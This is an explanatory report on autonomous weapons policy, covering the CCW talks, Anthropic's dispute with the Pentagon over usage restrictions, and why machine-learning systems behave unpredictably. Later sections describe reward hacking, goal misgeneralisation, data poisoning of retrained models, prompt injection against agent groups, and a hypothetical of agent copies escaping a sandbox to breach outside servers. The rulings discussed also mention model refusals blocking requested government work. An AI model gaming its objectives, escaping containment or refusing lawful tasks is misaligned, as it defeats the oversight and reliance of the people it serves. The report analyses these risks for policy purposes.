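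The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to write an instrument, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. This goes further than the old mandate, under which the experts wrote only a list of elements. The group will meet for ten days in each of the next two years, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 it will report to the parties and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The deadline is close to the one the treaty's supporters wanted, and Washington had proposed the ten days a year.

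The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to it and that the parties settled on "develop", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, which cited the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used the word "elaborate". The difference matters because states that agree to negotiate a protocol have accepted that a treaty is the goal. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles, mainly because they oppose a binding result. It also says that states agreed to open "formal negotiations", which goes further than the mandate.

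Those three governments could prevail over nearly a hundred because the CCW works by consensus. A single objection stops a decision, including one about procedure. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, and the annual meeting went ahead only informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2026 Russian objections forced organisers to cancel several formal sessions, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they couldn't carry out the formal review of the convention they had come for.

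Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty remained open, according to Anews. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts may well produce a treaty text by 2028 but can recommend adopting it as a protocol only if none of Russia, the United States and Israel objects.

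### The vote of 163 states

After the conference, the ICRC urged governments to honour a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Those states had backed a resolution asking the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations, which was put to a vote on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority. According to 日本時事新聞, the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

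Support has stayed almost level while the committee has asked for more. In its first resolution on the subject, in 2023, the committee mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The UN recorded 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The United States neither opposed that resolution nor abstained. India voted against it but was not among the five opponents in 2026. In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The vote was 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then passed the resolution, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, by 164 votes to 6.

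Support for negotiating is wide, but the 163 governments may not all want a binding treaty. An instrument can be a political declaration, and the campaign's own count of states that favour a legally binding one was 98. The Assembly also can't oblige anyone to negotiate, because resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

### Could states define the banned weapons?

The September characterisation resolves much of the sceptics' long-standing objection that states could not prohibit something they could not define. The American delegate said that agreement on the characterisation had "long eluded us", but every party, including Russia, eventually accepted it.

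The boundary between prohibited and permitted weapons remains undefined. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and a drone that attacks vehicles is often attacking the people in them too. Neither problem rules out a prohibition. Proportionality is at least as vague, and military lawyers apply it every day. Drafters could also turn "unpredictable" into verifiable duties, such as a minimum amount of testing in the conditions of use and a maximum time without contact.

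The exclusion in the characterisation may cause more trouble. A commander who approves a hundred strikes from a software-generated list has formally decided each target and its timing, so the rules would not apply. An army could avoid them by adding a nominal approval step. A treaty on this basis would also exclude most decision-support systems now in use, however little thought their users give to each approval.

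### Could anyone verify a ban?

Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but autonomy is mostly software. An update that leaves no visible trace can allow a drone previously controlled by a pilot to choose its own targets. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to read the code, which few armies would allow, and know that the same code would be on board in wartime, which nobody could guarantee.

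Wreckage sometimes helps show whether a weapon operated autonomously. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian officers concluded that a drone had flown autonomously because it appeared to have no antenna. That method would miss a drone that carried an antenna but didn't use it. Data logs could show how long a weapon searched and what it attacked, but the army that fired the weapon normally keeps the logs.

Treaties can work without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states adopted it before any army had used the weapons in war. It had 111 parties by May 2026. Supporters of binding limits often cite it, but armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers because ordinary weapons could replace them. Autonomy is useful to armies in many more ways, and some are already paying for it. A ban without inspections would probably restrain governments whose courts,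 journalists and allies would expose a violation, but it would do much less to restrain a government that could hide one.

### States that would not join

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the opponents in November include some of the main developers and users of these weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, if North Korea, Russia and China stayed outside, Japan would accept limits that its armed neighbours did not. Japan's government argued in 2024 for effective rules that include the states with advanced technology, in preference to binding rules.

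The history of the mine treaty supports both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines and the trade in them almost disappeared. But between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. The most threatened countries might likewise abandon a ban on autonomous weapons. Its supporters can reply that their proposal would restrict a threatened country much less than the mine treaty did, since the country could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, drones and tanks.

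Supporters could also pursue a treaty by other routes. Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama's delegate suggested exploring, lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, although the custom of deciding by consensus could stall that too. Before the November meeting, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as another possible forum, because no single state can block a vote there. In September, South Africa, which wants negotiations, and Russia, which does not want them, both warned against moving the subject out of the CCW. A treaty from the Assembly could come sooner and contain both of the ICRC's prohibitions, but it would also give Russia, the United States and Israel an easy reason not to join.

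## The case for withholding lethal authority until systems prove reliable

A government can bar machines from choosing targets until they prove reliable, and it does not need a treaty to do so. Supporters of this position accept that armed forces may use AI, including to find targets and plan operations. But they think present systems fail too often, and too unpredictably, to select and engage targets unsupervised.

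Unlike people who object on grounds of dignity, supporters of this conditional position would accept a machine that proved reliable. They disagree with Hegseth about who bears the burden of proof. He treats delay as the greater risk, which leaves critics to show that a system is dangerous. Supporters of the conditional position would require anyone who wants a weapon to fire unsupervised to show that it is reliable where it will be used and against the enemy it will face.

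Withholding lethal authority until a system is "dependable" requires a standard for dependability. Arkin would compare the machine with human soldiers. A stricter official might ask that it do better than soldiers, because a software fault in one drone is present in every drone that runs the same software. Without a standard, the condition can become a permanent ban or a formality, depending on who applies it.

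Suppliers can impose such a condition through contracts that bar customers from using a model in certain ways. Governments can refuse to buy a system until its developer certifies it. They can also buy it but require human supervision by default, and allow full autonomy only as an exception for a particular mission.

### Certification and supervision by default

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed both government measures in April 2026 and wants Congress to make them law. Developers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awarded them a contract. They would record the results in a model card, a document that describes a model's training data, the conditions in which testers validated it and the ways it is known to fail. Some commercial developers publish model cards voluntarily,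 but ARI would make them compulsory and have them also list the missions and environments for which the system was not certified.

ARI describes a case where such a card might have helped. The image-recognition software in the Pentagon's Maven system was initially trained on American footage of Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts tried to follow refugees with the software, but it was of little use until engineers added satellite images of Ukraine. A card that named Afghanistan as the only validated setting would have warned the analysts. ARI wants this check before purchase because a programme gains defenders once it is funded, and its training data and design are largely fixed by then.

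Certification would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of fielding commercial models within 30 days of their release. Developers often replace a language model outright, so each new version might need its own certificate.

To make commanders justify full autonomy, ARI proposes that a human supervisor get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt, which presumably covers the Phalanx.

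The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. ARI reports that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that extra time helps little after about seven. But one of the studies it cites tested drivers taking over from automated cars, and deciding whether a man on a screen is a fighter may take much longer than noticing a lorry ahead. ARI also writes that the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless when operators have ten seconds or less, and five seconds is well under that limit. Its example is the American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI defends five seconds as a bare minimum, which armies would have to supplement with training and better displays.

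The proposal also leaves open what the weapon does if the five seconds pass without an answer. If it fires, the person is only on the loop, an arrangement that ARI itself says becomes rubber-stamping in combat. The rule is much stronger than it first appears if the weapon holds fire, because the person is then in the loop.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried to impose the condition by contract. Much of the public evidence about what happened comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts.

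American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon was using Claude extensively for operational planning and other critical work, according to a repost of *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. Anthropic therefore objected only to some military uses of AI.

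In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI allows monitoring of Americans that existing law was not written to address. Better models could answer his objection to weapons but would do little to answer the one about surveillance, since they would make mass surveillance easier.

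Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

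Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

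### The rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. If the department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges were reluctant to spare one company financial harm by managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

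On 27 August Lin decided most of the San Francisco case in Anthropic's favour without a trial. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, that they had denied it a hearing beforehand, and that the designation itself was unlawful. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures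 against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. In the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary, she argues that the company fell within the definition, but this is probably an error, since that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

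### Why two statutes gave opposite results

The San Francisco case concerned Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition.

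The Washington case concerned Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to include arranging or controlling. A company that trains its model to decline certain tasks can meet that definition even if its motives are good. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them. They also said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

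This reading could affect companies other than Anthropic, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that the reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. The department can answer that the law still requires it to show that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the department had shown this.

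The disagreement came only partly from the statutes' wording. Lin concluded that officials were retaliating against speech, while the appeals court concluded that they were responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term they considered essential. They differed perhaps partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the ban on contractors' dealings, while the appeals court was judging only the Section 4713 determination. Both courts found that the department had skipped required procedures. Lin thought the errors mattered, but the appeals court's majority called them harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

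After the two rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider bans, so other agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

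### Two arguments from reliability

Anthropic argues that the people who train and test a model know best how it fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. Lin recorded as undisputed that language models can act against their trainers' goals, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. If such a model chooses the wrong target, nobody can undo the strike. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to say Claude was ready, so its warning deserves more weight than a sales claim would.

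Amodei referred to Claude's current ability and to "today's technology", which suggests that Anthropic could lift the restriction later, but neither phrase specifies what evidence would be enough. A judgement about Claude, a general-purpose language model, also doesn't establish whether a small recognition model can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

The Pentagon argues that commanders plan around what their tools will do, and that they can't do this with a model whose developer has trained it to refuse. Nobody can list in advance every request such a model will decline. Katsas found the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in important operations deeply sobering, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If an air-defence crew relied on a model to sort incoming missiles and it refused at the wrong moment,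 people could die, just as they could in a mistaken strike. A commander under fire may also not have time to request an exception. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request one.

This argument is weaker for Claude than it is in general. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited in San Francisco occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Claude's commercial version. The military version has fewer restrictions. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract clause, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The department tests each new model before using it and could look for refusals then. Its remaining fear is that Anthropic might train a future model to fail at tasks the company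 dislikes, in ways that testers would miss. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned this, but the appeals court thought the department could reasonably fear it. The danger would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", because the department could not have learned from a contract what is inside a model.

Both arguments can be right about the same model. Claude might choose the wrong target too often and also refuse lawful tasks too often, in which case nobody should build it into a weapon. Realistic trials could count both kinds of failure, but neither side appears to have published any counts. Fixing one kind of failure wouldn't necessarily fix the other. If Anthropic trained Claude never to refuse an order, the department's concern would largely disappear, but Claude would be no better at recognising civilians.

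### Who should set the limits?

Suppliers know their own models best and can revise their terms with every release, long before a legislature could act. They are also free to turn down work they think is wrong, as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier that takes on a critical role and then reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael's account of the phone call lends some support to this objection, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational control beyond its usage terms.

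A supplier's terms are also weak protection for the public. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it probably wouldn't know if someone broke the agreement. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Even if Anthropic's terms keep Claude out of a weapon, they can't stop the Pentagon from building it with a competitor's model, and competitors have commercial reasons to agree.

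The case for letting the executive decide rests on its responsibility for the whole outcome. Military leaders see classified intelligence about the enemy and must answer both for soldiers who die because a tool was missing and for civilians who die because it failed. A supplier sees only part of this. Voters can also remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The majority in Washington took this view, writing that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". The executive can also require proof without anyone's permission, as the Pentagon did in Directive 3000.09.

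But officials who set a condition can usually waive it, and the directive already allows this. A president who wanted unsupervised weapons would face few obstacles inside his own administration, and the public might not hear of the change for months.

A legislature can make the condition last by writing it into law. A statute would bind every supplier and every later administration, and legislators would have to defend it in public. It might also have defused the dispute with Anthropic. If Congress had already required human supervision of lethal engagements, a contract for "all lawful uses" would have excluded unsupervised engagements, and Anthropic could have signed it without giving up its restriction on weapons. The Pentagon would have had one rule for all its suppliers instead of negotiating separately with each.

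Congress is slow, though, and depends on the department for much of what it knows about these systems. A figure such as five seconds could be too short for one weapon and needlessly long for another, and lawmakers might take years to correct it. ARI's waiver reduces some of this rigidity, but it would no longer be an exception if commanders used it for every mission. Congress could detect that only if the notifications included how often commanders had used the waiver and what the weapons had then attacked.

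## Can the behaviour of a learning machine be predicted?

A commander must judge whether the civilian harm he expects from an attack is excessive, so he needs some idea of what his weapon will do. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus finds that some of the objections based on responsibility, dignity and the loss of human agency fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. But he still thinks autonomous weapons are problematic at present because they lack predictability.

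### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a machine unpredictable may mean that they can't foresee its output, can't understand its reasons, or can't put a limit on its effects in the field. A machine can have one of these faults without the others.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on output and defines predictability as the degree to which people can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This covers correct outcomes as well as errors. A drone that takes a sensible route nobody expected is unpredictable, even though it has made no mistake. If it mistakes every tractor for a tank, its behaviour is predictable.

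Testers often can't predict each output of a learning machine. But after running an image recogniser on thousands of pictures, they can estimate how many new pictures it will get wrong, as long as these resemble the old ones. Gunners similarly use firing tables to estimate how widely a hundred shells will scatter, without knowing where each one will land.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predicting what a system will do from understanding why it does it. People want AI to do what they expect, and to do it for reasons they can understand. A neural network with millions of parameters can have a long record of correct labels even if nobody can explain one of them. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay published at West Point, raises the question of whether an AI process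 whose outcome cannot be explained can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets. The legal test is whether an attacker can direct a weapon at a military objective, so a good enough record might satisfy it without an explanation.

An explanation of how a model identifies targets matters more when the weapon is used somewhere new. Suppose a model has learned to find tanks partly from the snow around them in its training images. It would score very well in winter, and only someone who knew it relied on snow would expect it to do worse in summer.

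Even a reliable and well-understood machine can have effects that its users don't foresee. Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. Its users can't know what it will find underground, so they can't know exactly what it will do there. Similarly, the ICRC noted in 2019 that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it at a time and place its user does not know. A pressure mine is the extreme case. It is easy to understand and works exactly as designed, but the soldier who buries it doesn't know who will step on it. By contrast, an opaque drone with one small charge can't do much harm over an empty stretch of sea, whatever it attacks.

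### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Training a model is a little like drawing a curve through known points. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with eleven points scattered around a parabola. The fitted curve stays near the true one where the points are close together, but it can be far off across a wide gap, where there are no data to constrain it. The model will still produce an answer for an input in the gap, and that answer may look no different from a well-founded one. The gap is easy to see on a graph when there is a single input variable, but an image contains thousands of values, which is far too many to graph.

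War produces many inputs that fall into such gaps. According to UNIDIR, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, accurate and similar to the data its developers used, and smoke, damage, jamming and deception all make such data harder to get. The institute expects failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is a fair description of individual mistakes, but it is too strong if it covers every kind of failure, since engineers can anticipate that fog will cause trouble. The US National Security Commission on AI similarly warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that models are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and that it is hard to know in advance where those limits are.

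*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers could change where a weapon works reliably without noticing. They might train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment that improves its results in the European trials may make it worse in the tropics, and they won't find out because they never test it there. This scenario is hypothetical, but it could arise simply because the budget for trials is limited.

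The error rate can also rise when nobody touches the software. Suppose a recogniser errs on 1% of familiar scenes and 10% of unfamiliar ones. In trials, 5% of the scenes are unfamiliar, so its total error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

The army then moves from open country into a city, where 40% of the scenes are unfamiliar:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%.

Over 10,000 scenes, the recogniser now makes 460 mistakes instead of 145. It makes 400 of them in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 50 before.

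An officer who had all these figures could have quickly forecast the increase, but he is unlikely to have them. Someone would need to identify which scenes are unfamiliar to the model, and these may look ordinary to a person. The 10% figure also comes from the unfamiliar scenes the testers managed to collect, and those in the real city may be harder.

The use of a place can also change while its appearance stays the same. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine software that ranks a site as a likely target because the site closely matches hostile sites from earlier conflicts. But civilians began using this kind of site to distribute supplies after developers collected the training data. Testing the software's pattern-matching would not reveal the problem, because the software matched the pattern correctly.

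### Objectives met in unintended ways

Developers often use scores to train software that plans or acts, but a score only approximates what they want. A system can then earn a high score without doing what the developers intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Suppose developers score a strike planner by the number of launchers that sensors report destroyed. The planner could score very well by attacking decoys, because the sensors would report those as destroyed launchers too.

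A system can learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly in training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of an agent that developers trained to cross obstacle courses and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent reached it every time. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, which on every training course had the same result as going for the coin.

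In a military version, a drone might train in exercises where enemy vehicles leave the road when it approaches and civilian vehicles drive on. The drone could learn to attack any vehicle that leaves the road. It would choose the right targets in every exercise, and the mistake might first become apparent when it attacked a frightened family that had pulled over.

Taddeo and colleagues describe results like these as formally correct but unwanted. They argue that such results can occur even if nobody made an error during development, or could have detected one, because the circumstances that trigger them arise only in use. The danger is greatest in systems that plan and act. A model that only labels images can surprise its makers in fewer ways, although it can still rely on the wrong clue, as in the snow example.

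### Change after fielding

Some changes in behaviour would come from the system's own learning. Stadelmann and colleagues know of no widely used language model that keeps learning after its release. But if armed forces do adopt continual learning, they will no longer be able to assume that two units of the same model work the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* points out that a soldier who can operate one M777 howitzer can operate any other. Two learning drones might leave the factory identical and behave differently after a month on different fronts, so a crew's experience with one would be a poor guide to the other.

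An enemy can also steer the change. Areej, writing in Homeland Security Newswire, warns that an adversary could use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what an adaptive system observes and create weaknesses in how it adapts. The attack doesn't require continual learning. It could work equally well against the unit that West and colleagues propose, which would retrain its drones' models every few days. Imagine it like this:

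1. For a week, the enemy drives ordinary supply lorries with an odd metal frame on the roof, in full view of the drones.
2. Analysts correctly label the vehicles as lorries and add the footage to the training data. The new model does better than the old one on recent pictures.
3. The enemy fits the same frame to its rocket launchers. The model has learned that a vehicle with this frame is a lorry, and it passes over them.

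The labels were all correct, and a test on older footage would reveal nothing because the frame doesn't appear there. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for civilians. If the enemy hides its launchers under a common type of tarpaulin, retraining on correctly labelled footage could lead the model to flag farm trucks that carry the same type.

An enemy can also exploit software that doesn't change. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an anomaly detector that flags only sharp departures from normal activity. A force that builds up slowly enough might never set it off, even though the same movements would worry an experienced analyst.

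A third danger is that a system's own output can be fed back to it as evidence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, point out that commanders may judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that informed it. For example, a model might label a barn as a launcher site and, after the strike, label the ruins as a destroyed launcher site. The staff would then record a success and add the picture to the next training set as a confirmed example. Annett and Giordano cite no case where this has happened. They propose continuous checks against conditions on the ground, which a force in a hurry will be tempted to skip.

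### Systems that meet other systems

Testers who understand two systems well may still not know how they will interact. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. If the neighbouring state has a similar patrol, its software may treat the return fire as an attack too. Both systems would be working as designed, but the two governments could end up in a firefight that neither had ordered. UNIDIR's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2023) also covers such "unintended interactions and emergent behaviours".

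Testers quickly face too many combinations to test. Five systems with ten settings each have 50 settings to test separately but 100,000 combinations (10⁵) to test together. In war, some of those systems belong to the enemy and aren't available for trials.

Errors also accumulate when one output depends on many others. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection model that classifies about 95% of images correctly. A large item may need 30 images, and the model gets the item wrong if it misclassifies any of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. If the errors were concentrated in the same few items, the model would get fewer items wrong. Errors can accumulate in the same way in a chain of military software, where one program detects, another identifies and a third ranks, whenever each program relies on the one before.

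AI agents build such chains for themselves as they work. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language-model agents that managed short tasks did much worse on long ones, partly because their errors accumulated. It also cites tests of groups of communicating agents, in which attackers who impersonated an agent or planted instructions succeeded up to 100% of the time when the group lacked adequate safeguards. In the design the paper proposes for Brazil's armed forces, agents may suggest countermeasures, but a person must approve anything that affects a weapon.

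### How machine errors differ from human ones

Someone who supervises a machine has to anticipate its errors, and people tend to do this by thinking of the mistakes they would make themselves. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that this is a bad guide, because machine errors have a different origin from human ones and so differ in kind. People overlook things when they are tired or have too much to read. A model produces the output that is most plausible given its training data, whether or not it is true, so it can fail on a question that no attentive person would get wrong.

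Their example is a question about a surgeon who is a boy's father and says that he can't operate on his own son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a language model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the answer to a similar riddle, common on the internet, which people use to expose the assumption that surgeons are men. The question was similar enough to the riddle that the model gave the riddle's answer, even though the question stated the correct one.

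This is one anecdote about a language model, and newer models may well get it right. We can't infer from it how often a drone's recogniser fails on easy pictures. Stadelmann and colleagues also go too far when they write that an AI system will report any result with optimistic confidence, because they list techniques for measuring a model's uncertainty. For instance, developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Stadelmann and colleagues reply that these techniques take a lot of computing power and expertise, are often absent from commercial products and still miss some confident errors. Computing power is particularly scarce on a small drone.

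They describe such errors as predictable to anyone who understands how the models work, which is only partly right. An analyst who knows the story of the surgeon can expect the model to make mistakes on scenes that nearly match a common pattern, such as a civilian convoy travelling in military formation, but she can't predict which convoy it will misjudge.

### General-purpose agents and weapons

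A group of general-purpose AI agents could both find unintended ways to score well and interact in ways nobody planned. Suppose a developer gives many copies of an agent a cybersecurity exercise, believing the copies can't reach each other or the internet. One copy finds a gap in the barriers and leaves a message where the others can read it. Some copies then break into an outside company's servers because information stored there would raise their scores.

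Testing a single agent might never reveal this danger, because it arises only when one copy can pass on what it has found to others. Even a developer who expected some kind of break-in might not be able to predict which agents would take part.

The Pentagon's planned network of agents for battle management and targeting could face the same combination if its agents can use tools and exchange messages. But we can't judge from an invented case how likely that is, and agents practising break-ins are much closer to such an attack than agents planning supply routes. War games with language models offer more direct evidence about military choices.

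The scenario has very little bearing on weapons themselves. The recogniser in a loitering drone doesn't make plans, exchange messages or look for its examiner's scoring rules, so the possibility of a software agent breaking out of a test is no reason to expect autonomous drones to turn on their owners. The recogniser is far more likely to fail because a street looks different from its training pictures.

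### Are soldiers any more predictable?

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that soldiers are unpredictable too. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, compares machines with human fighters in the same situation. In a civil war where fighters wear no uniform, neither a drone nor a soldier can tell them from civilians when nobody is fighting. Both should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the hostilities, for example by aiming a rifle at friendly troops. The article concedes that some participation is much harder to see, such as acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by telephone, and suggests that a cautious targeting program would treat such people as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence.

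Machines are easier to predict than soldiers in one respect. Testers can run a static model on the same 10,000 images every night for a month, which would not be practical with a platoon.

The comparison is less favourable when many machines share one model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 soldiers has an independent 2% chance of wrongly firing at a harmless object. On average, two of them will fire. Now suppose that 100 drones run one model that misjudges 2% of harmless objects, and that they all have much the same view. The average is still two shots per object, but all 100 drones fire at two objects out of 100 and none fire at the other 98. An average error rate would make the soldiers and the drones look equally dangerous, because it does not show whether errors happen together.

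Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, because a false rumour or a bad order can mislead a whole company. But some soldiers will doubt the rumour, and an officer can ask them what they saw. Officers have also spent their lives among people and know roughly what fear and exhaustion do to them. They have no such experience of a model that went into service last month. The comparison with soldiers therefore works best for a static model with a long record in familiar surroundings, and worst for one that keeps changing.

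### Limits on area, time and target

More usefully, the article also argues that the question is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and that commanders can influence this by choosing the conditions of use. They may not know what goes on inside the machine, but they can limit where it goes, how long it searches and what it carries.

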